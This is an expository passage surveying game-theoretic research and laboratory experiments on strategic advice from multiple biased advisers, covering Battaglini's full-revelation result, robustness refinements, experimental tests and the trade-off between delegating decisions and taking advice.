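When a single adviser is honest about one combination of facts, the decision-maker still has to guess the rest, and her answer can change his guess. A second adviser can supply the missing information. Battaglini proved that two advisers who both know the facts can reveal everything about two issues, however large their biases, as long as their bias vectors are not parallel.

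### Two advisers on one issue

Two advisers can sometimes reveal everything about a single issue too, but only through arrangements that break easily. Suppose two managers know what a project needs and both want a larger budget. The firm asks them separately and uses the lower figure. If one manager tells the truth, the other has no reason to lie, because the firm would ignore a higher figure and a lower one would reduce the budget.

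This works only if neither manager hears the other's answer. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, study advisers who speak in turn about one issue. They find that no equilibrium reveals everything and that the decision-maker never benefits from consulting both advisers if they are biased in the same direction. The managers could also agree in advance to exaggerate. If each wants $100,000 more than the project needs and both add $100,000, neither gains by breaking the agreement, since a higher figure changes nothing and a lower one cuts the budget.

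Battaglini shows that when one adviser wants too much and the other too little, full revelation is possible only if the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible needs. For a project that needs between $1 million and $2 million, the limit is $500,000. Even below the limit, his example equilibrium depends on the firm reacting strangely when the reports conflict. Suppose one adviser wants $200,000 too much and the other $200,000 too little. If the first says $1.50 million and the second says $1.49 million, the firm concludes that the project needs only $1 million. This deters lying, because whichever adviser lied would have preferred the result of telling the truth, but the two reports give the firm no reason to choose $1 million.

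Battaglini rules out such equilibria by allowing for mistakes. Suppose each adviser has a small chance of seeing a wrong figure, drawn at random from the same distribution as the needs. When the reports differ, the most likely explanation is that one adviser is mistaken. The firm cannot tell which, so it should set a budget about halfway between the two reports. An adviser who exaggerates can then raise the budget by about half the exaggeration. Battaglini proves that when the advisers report on a single fact, no equilibrium in which both tell the truth survives such mistakes, whatever their biases. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any form survives.

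### Two advisers on two issues

Suppose the firm funds two projects and consults an engineer and a manager. The first project needs $5 million and the second $2 million, so the state is (5, 2), and both advisers know it. The engineer wants an extra $1 million for the first project and agrees with the firm about the second, so his bias vector is (1, 0). The manager wants an extra $1 million for each project, so her bias vector is (1, 1).

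The firm asks each adviser for the state's component along the other adviser's bias:

1. The engineer reports the component along the manager's bias, 1 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 7. This is the total that the projects need.
2. The manager reports the component along the engineer's bias, 1 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 5. This is what the first project needs.
3. The firm finds the budgets that fit both reports. Since a₁ = 5 and a₁ + a₂ = 7, it sets a₂ = 2.

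The engineer wants a larger first budget, but only the manager's report affects that budget. He can change only the second budget, where he wants what the firm wants. The manager wants a larger total, but only the engineer's report affects the total. She can only move money between the projects, and she gains nothing by doing so because she wants the same excess for both.

If the engineer says 8 instead of 7, the firm sets budgets of 5 and 3. He wanted 6 and 2, so his squared loss rises from 1 to 2. If the manager says 6 instead of 5, the firm sets budgets of 6 and 1. She wanted 6 and 3, so her loss rises from 2 to 4.

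The general proof works because an adviser's loss differs from the firm's only by a constant and the term −2b·(a − θ). If the other adviser is honest, the firm always chooses an action for which b·a equals b·θ, so this term is zero whatever this adviser says. Her loss is then the firm's loss plus a constant, and she minimises it by telling the truth. The method fails if the biases are parallel, because both advisers would then report on the same combination of needs and the firm could not work out the two budgets.

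The argument holds however large the biases are. If the engineer wanted an extra $1 billion for the first project and the manager an extra $1 billion for each, they would still report 7 and 5. Battaglini concludes that what matters is the direction in which an adviser would most like to move the action from the decision-maker's ideal, not how far the adviser's own ideal is from it.

That direction depends on the adviser's priorities as well as her bias, so two advisers who want the same budgets can still be useful together. Suppose both want an extra $1 million for each project, but one cares twice as much about the first project as about the second. Starting from the right budgets, that adviser would push in the direction (2, 1) and the other in the direction (1, 1). These directions are not parallel, so the firm can use them in place of the bias vectors.

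Battaglini applied the result to congressional committees. According to one theory, committees exist to inform the rest of the chamber, and single-issue models implied that such committees should have moderate views. But he cited data from the political scientist Keith Krehbiel that showed a significant ideological bias in about a third of committees, including Armed Services and Foreign Affairs. Battaglini replied that extreme committees can still be informative if they are extreme in different directions. His reply answers an objection to the theory but is not evidence for it. He called for new data on how committees' conflicts differ across issues.

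The Clean Air Act debate, his opening example, fits the model only loosely. On the simplest reading of the model, each side should have been most credible on the other side's issue, where it had no bias, but each side talked mostly about its own issue.

The firm does need to know the directions of the biases. Suppose it believes that the manager wants the same excess for both projects, when she actually wants an extra $1.1 million for the first and $1 million for the second. She gains a little by moving money to the first project, so she reports 5.05 instead of 5. If her biases were $110 million and $100 million, she would report 10. So if the firm is even slightly wrong about the direction of a bias, the size of the bias matters again.

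### Private agreements and the order of reports

The engineer and the manager both want a larger first budget, so they might try to arrange one in private. Budgets of 6 and 2.5 would reduce his loss from 1 to 0.25 and hers from 2 to 0.25. To get them, he would have to report 8.5 and she 6. But if he expects her to report 6, he does better to report 8, which gives him the 6 and 2 he wants. If she expects him to report 8, she does better to report 5.5. He would then report 7.5, she would report 5.25, and their reports would keep moving back toward 7 and 5.

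Battaglini proves that, with squared losses, no other pair of reports is stable given how the firm responds. The equilibrium is therefore collusion-proof, meaning that the advisers have no other pair of reports that both would prefer and stick to. The proof covers only agreements that cannot be enforced. With an enforceable contract, the engineer and the manager could get their budgets of 6 and 2.5.

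The firm must also keep each adviser from hearing the other's report. Suppose the manager hears the engineer's figure before she gives hers. If he says 8, her best reply is 5.5, and the firm sets budgets of 5.5 and 2.5. Each adviser then has a loss of 0.5, so both do better than if they had told the truth. Battaglini shows that advisers who report in turn still tell the truth if their biases are at right angles, as when one wants more money only for the first project and the other only for the second.

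### When budgets have limits

Battaglini assumed that the facts could take any value, so every pair of reports described a possible state. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show how his method can fail without this assumption. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's method, the right-wing analyst reports how much education needs and the left-wing analyst reports how much the military needs. If they report 70% and 60% of the budget, the policymaker cannot follow both, and the analysts' incentives depend on what she does instead.

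In this case, she can threaten to give everything to healthcare if the reports are incompatible. Each analyst would then get nothing for the cause he favours, so neither gains by causing a conflict. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the range of facts is bounded, full revelation is possible at every size of bias only if some outcome is as far as possible from what both advisers are pushing for. Giving everything to healthcare is such an outcome here. For two separate budgets with upper and lower limits, such an outcome exists whenever there is no budget that one adviser wants to be larger than the firm does and the other wants to be smaller.

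When no such outcome exists, even a tiny bias can prevent full revelation. Suppose two projects each need between $1 million and $2 million. One adviser wants an extra $600,000 for each, and the other wants the first project to get $10,000 less than it needs. If both projects need the minimum, the first adviser prefers every other pair of budgets to the right one. The firm can therefore get her to tell the truth only by setting minimum budgets whenever the second adviser says both projects need the minimum. But then he will also say so when the first project needs slightly more.

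An adviser gains from that lie only when both needs are very close to the minimum, so the firm may lose little if it doesn't learn everything. Ambrus and Takahashi also prove that, under mild conditions, two advisers can convey some information however large their biases are, unless the biases point in exactly opposite directions. In their construction, the advisers say which of a series of nested regions contains the facts. If they disagree, the decision-maker acts on the answer that both of them like less. By contrast, a single adviser with large enough biases may be unable to say anything credible.

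Giving everything to healthcare would be an extreme response to a small disagreement, particularly if one analyst had only made a slight mistake. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also look for equilibria in which similar reports lead to similar actions. They find that on a two-dimensional map with a smooth edge, such as a disc, no fully revealing equilibrium has this property, however small the biases are, unless they point in the same direction.

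The policymaker's set of possible budgets has corners instead of a smooth edge, so a milder rule works. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, call it the min rule. Each analyst reports both needs, and the policymaker uses the lower figure for each need. If one says 40% for education and 30% for the military, and the other says 36% and 33%, she sets 36% and 30% and gives the remaining 34% to healthcare. An analyst who lies can reduce spending on the cause he favours but cannot increase it.

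Meyer and colleagues also use the rule when the decision-maker does not know the directions of the biases. With two issues, she needs to know only the two most different directions the biases might have. So if a firm knows only that neither adviser wants less than either project needs, it can use the lower figure for each project. The rule requires less knowledge of the biases than Battaglini's method, but it does not always prevent collusion. If both advisers want an extra $300,000 for each project, they can agree to overstate both needs by that amount, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. Meyer and colleagues report that when there are two issues and the biases are of unknown and possibly unlimited size, no other fully revealing equilibrium prevents collusion if the min rule does not.

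A limit on the decision-maker's choices can be harmless or damaging, depending on which choices it excludes. Suppose one adviser wants more for the first project, the other wants more for the second, and their biases may be very large. A cap on total spending does no harm, because if the advisers' reports respect the cap, the firm can always give each project the lower of the two figures reported for it. But a minimum can do harm. Suppose the firm has to spend at least $10 million in total. The adviser who favours the first project says the projects need $6 million and $4 million, and the other says $4 million and $6 million. If the first adviser is lying, the firm can punish her only by keeping the first budget at $4 million or below. If the second is lying, it must keep the second budget at $4 million or below. Since the firm doesn't know who is lying, it would have to do both, and the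 total would then be at most $8 million, which is below the minimum.

### When advisers make mistakes

Under the min rule, small mistakes change the decision only slightly, but Meyer and colleagues assume that nobody expects mistakes. A firm that does expect them would not always believe the lower figure. *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (Battaglini, 2004) shows that when advisers have noisy information, the decision-maker can never learn everything they know. He has to choose between getting honest reports and combining as many reports as possible.

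For example, suppose one adviser is biased only about the first project, the other is biased only about the second, and each estimates both needs with independent errors of about $100,000. The firm can get honest figures by asking each adviser only about the project she is not biased about, but it then has only one estimate for each project. Averaging two honest estimates would reduce the typical error to about $71,000, but one of them would have to come from a biased adviser. Battaglini finds that this loss of accuracy disappears as the advisers' information becomes more precise. It also disappears as the number of advisers grows, even if they all have large and similar biases.

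Mistakes matter more when the biases are nearly parallel. Suppose the engineer still wants more money only for the first project, but the manager's bias is only 10 degrees away from his. For every extra dollar she wants for the first project, she wants about 18 cents more for the second. She reports the first project's need, and the engineer reports the component of the needs along her bias, which is cos 10° times the first need plus sin 10° times the second. To find the second budget, the firm calculates

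a₂ = (engineer's report − cos 10° × manager's report) / sin 10°.

Dividing by sin 10°, or about 0.17, magnifies any error in the reports. If the two reports' errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, the error in the second budget has a standard deviation √(1 + cos² 10°)/sin 10°, or about 8.1, times as large. So if each report is typically off by $10,000, the first budget will also typically be off by $10,000, but the second will typically be off by about $81,000.

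| Angle between the biases | Error in the second budget, relative to the error in each report |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.0 |
| 45° | 1.7 |
| 30° | 2.6 |
| 10° | 8.1 |
| 5° | 16.2 |

This calculation assumes that the firm treats both reports as exact, so it is not an equilibrium result. A firm that knew about the errors would give more weight to its prior beliefs, and the advisers would respond to that. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If both advisers mistook the state for the same wrong one, the firm would act on that state and the mistake would not be magnified. Even so, the table casts doubt on the practical value of Battaglini's claim that full revelation is possible even when the two biases lie almost along the same line.

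*Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) shows that a code can make advice from two imperfectly informed advisers almost fully revealing, even on a single issue. Suppose a project may need up to $100 million. The firm divides this range into 100 cells of $1 million each, grouped into ten blocks of ten. One adviser reports the right cell's position within its block. The other adds that position to the block's number and reports only the last digit of the sum.

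For example, cell 34 is fourth in the fourth block, so the first adviser reports 4 and the second reports 8. The firm subtracts 4 from 8 to find the block. If the first adviser says 5 instead, the firm chooses the fifth cell of the third block, cell 25. If she says 3, it chooses cell 43. If the second adviser says 9, it chooses cell 44. Any lie by one adviser moves the budget by at least $9 million, so an adviser who wants up to $4 million too much or too little will tell the truth. If the firm sets the budget at the middle of the cell, the budget will be within $500,000 of what the project needs.

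Every pair of reports points to some cell, so the firm never receives an impossible combination. The code therefore also works if each adviser has a small enough chance of seeing a completely wrong figure. But it can fail if the advisers always make slight errors. An adviser whose estimate is close to the edge of a cell cannot tell which cell the other adviser has in mind, and a mismatch would move the budget by millions. She may then change her report to make a mismatch less harmful, the other adviser may adjust in response, and the code can fail even far from the edges.

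Ambrus and Lu offer two remedies. In the first, one adviser starts by announcing how to divide the range into cells, one of which covers every figure the other adviser could have seen. In the second, the advisers report to a neutral mediator. If their reports are incompatible, the mediator misleads the decision-maker at random, so that the advisers' expected loss is infinite. This threat requires an unlimited range of facts and actions, so it is more useful as a proof of what is possible than as a model for real organisations.

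All these codes require both advisers to know exactly how the decision-maker will combine their answers. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-free equilibria in cheap talk games*, studies equilibria that do not need such coordination. He finds that, for fixed biases, these equilibria cannot reveal everything, even when the range of possible facts is very large. In these equilibria, the decision-maker benefits from consulting advisers with small, opposite biases.

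### Asking advisers about the same facts

In Battaglini's equilibrium, the engineer and the manager answer different questions, so their reports never confirm or contradict each other. A decision-maker can instead ask both advisers the same question and compare their answers. If they have seen the same evidence, a disagreement proves that someone is lying but not who. The decision-maker then needs a response that would make either adviser regret lying. With three such advisers, he can believe the two who agree, unless they have colluded.

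*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies two advisers with identical preferences who choose what to investigate before they report. In its example, the decision-maker starts out 45% sure of one of two possible states. The advisers' favorite investigation would leave him either 30% or 60% sure. A single adviser would misreport either result, because she prefers the action he would take after the other one. With two advisers, the decision-maker can respond to conflicting reports as if he were 40% sure. He then chooses a compromise that both advisers like less than the action he would take if they both told the truth, whichever result they found.

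Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists for the investigation the advisers like best, but it may not exist for others. In the same example, the advisers would not honestly report an investigation that settled the question completely, because it would lead to the actions that are worst for them. Comparing reports can therefore make advisers honest about what they choose to investigate, which may not be what the decision-maker most wants to know. This method also depends on both advisers seeing the same result. If their errors were independent, even honest advisers would sometimes disagree.

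The decision-maker cannot compare answers if each adviser knows about something different. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) considers senders who each have their own state, high or low, and compete for a receiver to select them. Unlike advisers in cheap talk, the senders commit in advance to how they will reveal information. The paper identifies a family of selection rules under which truthful signalling is an equilibrium. One requirement is that the receiver never selects a sender whose state is known to be low.

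Competition between advisers also works differently when lying is costly. In *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), two sources report on the same facts, and misreporting is costly. Some equilibria reveal everything, but, oddly, they require that the decision-maker would disbelieve two sources who agreed on the correct figure. This is because, in some states, one source is supposed to exaggerate, at a cost, while the other tells the truth. Without the threat of disbelief, the first source would tell the truth too and avoid that cost.

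In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) use a more plausible equilibrium of this model to ask whether an audience choosing between two actions benefits from a second news source with the opposite bias. Both sources tell the truth when the facts clearly favour one action, but sometimes distort the facts when the choice is close. The second source can expose the first one's distortions, but it also adds its own.

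Sanesi and Vaccari find that the audience does not always gain from competition, since a sufficiently sceptical audience can learn almost everything from a single source. They therefore use the same test of plausible beliefs to select one equilibrium with a single source and one with two, and compare them. The audience is better off with two sources if misreporting is costly enough for the second. Society as a whole may still lose if the first source cares much more about the outcome than the audience and the second source do, because its distortions may then benefit it by more than they harm everyone else.

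## Experiments with human advisers

The theory assumes that advisers lie whenever they gain by it and that decision-makers draw the right conclusions from what they hear. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions, because the experimenters know the facts and set the payoffs.

Most of these experiments have one adviser and one issue. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) summarises the results. Advice becomes less informative as the adviser's bias grows, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But advisers tell the truth more often than they would in equilibrium, which economists call over-communication, and decision-makers believe them too readily. With two advisers and two issues, advisers reveal everything in the best equilibrium, so people can only match the prediction or fall short of it.

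### Two advisers and four possible answers

*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) reduced Battaglini's two-adviser method to two questions, left or right and up or down. A computer picked one of the four combinations at random and showed it to both advisers. Each adviser recommended a combination, and the decision-maker then chose one. The 492 participants, all students at National Taiwan University, each played one of eight versions for 50 rounds, in fixed roles but with changing partners. They earned about $28 on average.

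In the basic version, the payoffs in points when the correct answer is "left, up" are as follows.

| Decision | First adviser | Second adviser | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Right, up | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Left, down | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Right, down | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Neither adviser likes the correct decision best. But the first adviser does better with left than with right, whether the other half of the decision is up or down, so he can be honest about left or right. The second adviser can be honest about up or down for the same reason.

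For each adviser, there is one state in which the best choice depends on whether the other adviser is honest. When the correct answer is "left, down", the first adviser gets 20 points if the decision is "left, down", 60 if it is "right, up" and none if it is "right, down". Lying gets him 60 points if the second adviser also lies, but nothing if she honestly says "down". He should tell the truth only if he is at least 69% sure that she will. Lai and colleagues also tested "aligned" payoffs, under which each adviser does better by being honest about one question whatever the other adviser says.

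The table compares the decisions in the last 30 rounds with those in the most informative equilibrium. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, or 33% when there are three states.

| Version | Correct in equilibrium | Correct in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, basic payoffs | 50% | 39% |
| One adviser, aligned payoffs | 50% | 45% |
| Two advisers, basic payoffs | 100% | 48% |
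| Two advisers, aligned payoffs | 100% | 73% |
| Two advisers, basic payoffs, one question each | 100% | 84% |
| The same, with only three states | 100% | 67% |

A second adviser helped under both sets of payoffs, but much more when the payoffs were aligned. With basic payoffs, advisers answered their own question truthfully only 33% to 43% of the time in the states where honesty depended on the other adviser.

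Decision-makers gave advisers little reason to be honest. If the first adviser said "right, up" and the second said "left, down", the decision-maker should have believed each on one question and chosen "right, down". Only 52% did so, and 33% chose "right, up", the outcome the first adviser liked best when the truth was "left, down". In that state, an honest recommendation earned the first adviser 21.3 points on average, while the two most common lies earned 21.2 and 23.0. The advisers' dishonesty in turn gave decision-makers less reason to combine the recommendations as they should have.

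When Lai and colleagues let each adviser answer only one question, the share of honest answers in the difficult states rose to between 79% and 89%, and decision-makers followed the combined advice more often, at least 91% of the time. In theory the restriction should not matter, because full revelation is an equilibrium with or without it, but it made clear to everyone which question each adviser was answering and made contradictory advice impossible.

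These results support the part of Battaglini's argument in which advisers answer separate questions honestly and the decision-maker combines their answers. They do not show that people can work out which questions to ask, because the experimenters built the questions into the payoffs. In Battaglini's theory, the questions follow from the directions of the advisers' biases.

In the three-state version, "right, down" was never the correct answer, so one adviser's lie could produce a pair of answers that described no possible state. Ambrus and Takahashi had identified this problem in theory. To keep both advisers honest, the decision-maker would have to respond to the impossible pair with "left, up" at least 80% of the time. That would be odd, because "left, up" is correct only if both advisers gave a wrong answer. Decision-makers chose it 21% of the time. In the states where an adviser could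 gain from such a lie, honest answers fell from 89% to 40% for the first adviser and from 79% to 41% for the second. Battaglini's test, which allows for small mistakes by advisers, rules out the honest equilibrium, so his theory would predict this failure.

### Two advisers on two circles

Vespa and Wilson gave decision-makers a much harder problem. The state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles. Each circle had 360 positions, so there were 129,600 possible combinations. Two advisers saw both points and recommended a position on each circle. Each player earned $20 if the decision matched their ideal, minus $8 for every 45 degrees of distance from it, with a minimum of $5. Because circles have no edges, every pair of recommendations corresponded to a possible state.

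The 249 participants were students at New York University. In the main versions, they spent five rounds in each of the three roles and then five more as decision-makers, responding to recommendations from earlier rounds. Those last rounds tested inference alone, since the decisions no longer affected the advisers' pay.

The two biases were always at right angles to each other and about 60 degrees in size, and only their directions changed between versions. The last column of the table shows how accurate decisions were, on a scale from 0% (a random guess) to 100% (the exact state).

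| First adviser's bias on each circle | Second adviser's bias on each circle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 77% |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 56% |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 39% |

In the first version, the decision-maker can follow each adviser on the circle where that adviser has no bias. Nearly a quarter of decisions in this version matched the state exactly, compared with only one in 665 in the other two versions combined.

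An example shows what the third version required. Suppose the correct positions are 100° and 200°. The first adviser adds his bias once and recommends 55° and 245°. The second adds hers twice and recommends 190° and 290°. All four figures are wrong, but the first adviser's errors cancel in the total (55 + 245 = 300), and the second's cancel in the difference (290 − 190 = 100). Only 100° and 200° have both that total and that difference. As in Battaglini's method, each adviser is reliable about the combination that matches the other's bias.

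Decision-makers did not combine the reports in this way. In the third version, they should have adjusted their choice on each circle by half the gap between the recommendations on the other circle. Vespa and Wilson estimate that the actual adjustments were 2% and 5% of the gap, neither distinguishable from zero. Decision-makers should also have made a large adjustment in the second version, but Vespa and Wilson found no clear sign that they did.

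Instead, most people treated the circles as separate problems. When the advisers' biases pointed in opposite directions, most people averaged the two recommendations, usually giving more weight to the less biased adviser. When the biases pointed the same way, more than half took the less extreme recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the smaller bias. Many others averaged the two recommendations. In the example, someone who averaged on the first circle and subtracted 45° on the second would choose 122.5° and 200°. The second answer is exactly right, and the error on the first would cost $4.

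The advisers' behavior was closer to what the theory predicts. On average, they added roughly their own bias to the truth. In the first version, 82% of their exaggerations were within 10 degrees of the predicted direction, but this share fell to 59% in the second and 49% in the third.

Vespa and Wilson attribute most of the lost accuracy in the second and third versions to the decision-makers. In the third version, decision-makers would have reached 72% accuracy if they had used the reports as the theory recommends, and 59% if they had treated the circles separately but as well as possible. They actually reached 39%, so neglecting the link between the circles accounts for 13 points of the shortfall and handling each circle poorly accounts for another 20. Some of those 20 points may reflect the unusual design, since decision-makers sometimes went the wrong way around a circle when both advisers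 exaggerated heavily.

The results did not change substantially in two extensions. One gave participants more practice, with 15 final rounds as decision-makers instead of five, and the other showed them both issues on a single map.

### Recommending one of two projects

Chung and Harbaugh (2019), in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, tested the case of an adviser who wants the client to choose either of two projects rather than neither. The adviser knows which project, A or B, is worth $10 to the client and which is worth nothing. The client also has an alternative worth a random amount between $0 and $10, so without advice he should choose a project half the time.

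Eighty business students at Indiana University took part, in four sessions. Everyone played ten rounds of each of the same four treatments. In the first, the adviser earned $8 if the client chose either project. In the second, she earned $10 for A and $5 for B. In the third, she was equally likely to have either of these pay schemes, and the client did not know which. In the fourth, she again earned $8 for either project, but B was worth at most $5 to the client.

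The table covers the last five rounds of each treatment. A false claim for A means recommending A when B was the better project.

| Treatment | False claims for A | False claims for B | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Higher pay for A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Unknown pay: adviser paid more for A | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Unknown pay: adviser paid equally | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
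| B worth less to the client | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

When projects A and B paid advisers equally, the advisers were mostly honest, and clients followed 79% of their recommendations. When A paid more, advisers pushed A and clients became suspicious of recommendations for it. When clients did not know the pay scheme, even advisers with equal pay lied in favour of B, because a recommendation for A looked biased. In the last treatment, advisers pushed the project that clients were already inclined to choose, which is the pandering that Che and colleagues had predicted.

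The directions of the lies fit the theory, but their frequency does not fit a model in which advisers don't mind lying. In that model, advice in the last three treatments would be worthless, because advisers would lie every time they had a reason to. In the experiment, only 7 of the 40 advisers lied in at least 80% of such cases, and 8 lied in fewer than 20%. Chung and Harbaugh therefore assume that people dislike lying to different degrees. Their model then has only one equilibrium, which rules out babbling.

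This reluctance to lie also kept advice useful when clients did not know the adviser's motives. The recommended project was the better one about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected under pure cheap talk. Diehl and Kuzmics had shown that a slight dislike of lying can protect some equilibria against uncertainty about motives, but many of these advisers disliked lying more strongly.

Clients were often too suspicious. When the adviser earned more from A, a recommendation for A was right 68% of the time, so a client who cared only about expected earnings would have accepted it in 68% of cases, but clients accepted it in only 45%. Risk aversion could explain some of this gap. Clients may have trusted recommendations for B slightly too much when they didn't know the pay scheme, accepting 72% when 66% would have been best, but four sessions are too few to settle this. Over the whole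 experiment, clients earned about $27 on average. They would have earned $30 by responding to the advice in the best way and $20 by ignoring it.

Chung and Harbaugh treat each session as a single observation, so their tests use four data points per treatment. The treatments also always came in the same order, so some of the later lying may be a habit advisers learned in earlier treatments.

Exactly one project was good in the experiment, which made it unusually easy to infer that praise for A was criticism of B. When a manager ranks two projects with independent needs, the firm has to realise that moving one project up the list should lower its estimate for the other. The experiment does not show whether people would make this second inference unprompted.

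### Honesty and trust

Over-communication means that the theory's limits are too strict for many human advisers. An adviser who dislikes lying may give useful advice on a single issue even with a bias above 1/4.

Trusting a biased adviser is a mistake if advisers lie whenever they benefit from it, but it may also be reasonable if some advisers dislike lying. Fries and Parra (2025), in *Cheap talk and honesty*, designed an experiment to separate mistaken trust from trust based on the possibility of honesty. A decision-maker guesses a secret number after hearing from a biased adviser. The treatments vary whether the adviser can give informed advice and how hard it is for the decision-maker to respond to it in a sophisticated way. In a plan for a follow-up, Fries and Parra (2026) report that the possibility of honesty made advice more informative and decision-makers more responsive, as they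 had predicted. But the guesses were noisier than expected, with one cluster at the number people would have guessed without advice.

Over-communication is common, but Lai and colleagues did not find it in their games with one adviser. They suggest that advisers who could honestly reveal part of the truth had less need to choose between lying and following their interests. In *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, Cabrales, Feri and colleagues observed some advisers deceiving decision-makers even when the two sides' interests did not conflict.

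A second adviser does not always help either. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari studied two advisers with opposing interests who knew the same facts and had to pay to misreport them. Adding the second adviser did not give decision-makers more information, and they learned less than the theory predicted. In the Taiwanese experiment, by contrast, the second adviser could be honest about a question on which the first could not.

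### Does a failed inference refute the theory?

Under Battaglini's theorem, advisers have no reason to lie if the decision-maker combines their reports correctly. Decision-makers in the experiment with circles did not combine the reports correctly, so the results are consistent with the theorem. However, they contradict the prediction that ordinary people will reach the fully revealing equilibrium by themselves whenever one exists.

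The reports nevertheless contained much of the information. Applying a simple formula to the same recommendations would have raised accuracy from 56% to 81% in the second version and from 39% to 72% in the third. But the advisers were reporting to people, and might have behaved differently had they known a formula would process their reports. Vespa and Wilson propose testing this with computers as decision-makers.

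They also suggest changing the questions. In the third version, the decision-maker could ask one adviser for the total of the two positions and the other for the difference, so that neither would need to give figures distorted by bias. Another version of the Taiwanese experiment offers some support for this idea. One adviser could say only whether the answer was in the pair "left, up" and "right, down" or in the pair "left, down" and "right, up", while the other said "up" or "down". Decision-makers again chose correctly 84% of the time. They could combine two different kinds of answer when they knew from the format what each adviser was reporting, although four possible states are far easier to handle than 129,600.

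The failure with three states is harder to blame on a lack of training. Even a well-trained decision-maker would have refused to choose "left, up" after the impossible pair, because it was the least plausible answer, so the result counts against the equilibrium itself.

Neglecting the links between issues might even help a decision-maker who has only one adviser. The manager discussed earlier wants extra money, and her longer projects tend to cost more. If the firm used her report on time only to set the schedule, she could not raise the budget by exaggerating, so she would tell the truth. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5 and a bias of one standard deviation, the firm's expected loss would fall by 50%, compared with 21% for a firm that recognised the correlation and played the two-message equilibrium. Neither the Taiwanese experiment nor the one with circles shows whether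 people neglect correlations in this way, because the two issues were independent in every version except the one with three states, where decision-makers received advice on both.

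## Handing over some decisions and taking advice on the rest

A firm that understands the link between time and money can still get honest reports about time if it makes sure in advance that the reports won't affect the budget. It can fix the budget before asking about the schedule, or it can delegate the budget decision to the manager.

### Delegating the budget or fixing it

The manager in the earlier example wanted b more money than the project needed but agreed with the firm about time. The project's needs for money and time each had mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r. The comparison below was calculated directly from that invented example and is not a published result.

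With no advice, the firm sets both the budget and the schedule at zero and expects a loss of 2. If it delegates the budget, the manager sets it at θ₁ + b, and the firm loses b². Her report on time then affects only the schedule, so she tells the truth and the firm loses nothing on the schedule. If the firm instead fixes the budget at zero in advance, it expects to lose 1 on the budget and still loses nothing on the schedule. Delegating the budget is therefore better than fixing it when b is below 1, which means her bias is smaller than the typical variation in how much money projects need.

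The firm can do better still by letting the manager choose the budget up to a limit. If the manager wants less than the limit, the project must need very little, and her choice is closer to what it needs than the limit would be. The table below gives the firm's expected loss for a correlation of 0.5. The second column is for a firm that keeps both decisions, makes no commitment and plays the two-message equilibrium.

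| Bias on money | Advice on both issues | Budget fixed | Budget delegated | Budget delegated with the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1 | 4 | 0.96 |

In this example the firm could also delegate the schedule without losing anything, since the manager agrees with it about time. The firm has a reason to keep that decision only if it knows something she does not, such as a client's deadline.

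All three arrangements require commitment. Suppose the firm has promised a fixed budget and then hears an honest report of θ₂. It now expects the project to need rθ₂ in money, and changing the budget to that amount would reduce its expected loss by r², or 0.25 in the example. A manager who expects this change will slant her report on time, as she did before. Under delegation, the firm must be unable to overrule the manager, because once she has chosen a budget, the firm can subtract b to find out what the project needs and would want to switch to that amount.

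A separate decision-maker can supply the commitment. If a finance office sets the budget without seeing the manager's report on the schedule, it cannot use that report. Setting budgets irrevocably at the start of the year, before managers report on schedules, would have the same effect. But the separation must hold, because the firm would gain on any one project by passing an honest report to the finance office, and a manager who suspects it will do so has a reason to exaggerate again.

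### How the number of issues matters

On a single issue, delegation often does better than advice. At a bias of 1/10, advice on the uniformly distributed budget left the firm with a loss of 0.031. If the firm let the adviser set the budget, it would lose only 0.01. With this distribution, delegation does better at every bias small enough for her advice to be informative.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that extra issues improve advice but not full delegation. A manager who can set every budget overspends on each project by the amount of her bias, however many projects there are. If she ranks similar, independent projects instead, the firm's loss per project falls as their number grows. A ranking does better than full delegation once there are four projects if her bias is 1/5, or 16 if it is 1/10. If she always wants the largest possible budget, she will choose it for every project she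 controls, and only a ranking will reveal anything about their needs.

Under partial delegation, the decision-maker offers a limited menu of actions and commits to whichever one the adviser picks. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that this is never worse for him than cheap talk. He can offer the same actions he would take after each message in the cheap-talk equilibrium, and the adviser will pick the one her message would have led to. He may also find a better menu. Any advantage comes entirely from his commitment, since in cheap talk he can take only actions that he would still want to take after hearing her.

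### Choosing who decides

An organisation may have many advisers and several people who could make each decision. *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher, 2022) studies a headquarters that must design two products. The best design of each depends on two independent, uniformly distributed attributes. Each manager sees one rough signal about each attribute. The headquarters can keep both decisions or delegate either one, but cannot give both to the same manager.

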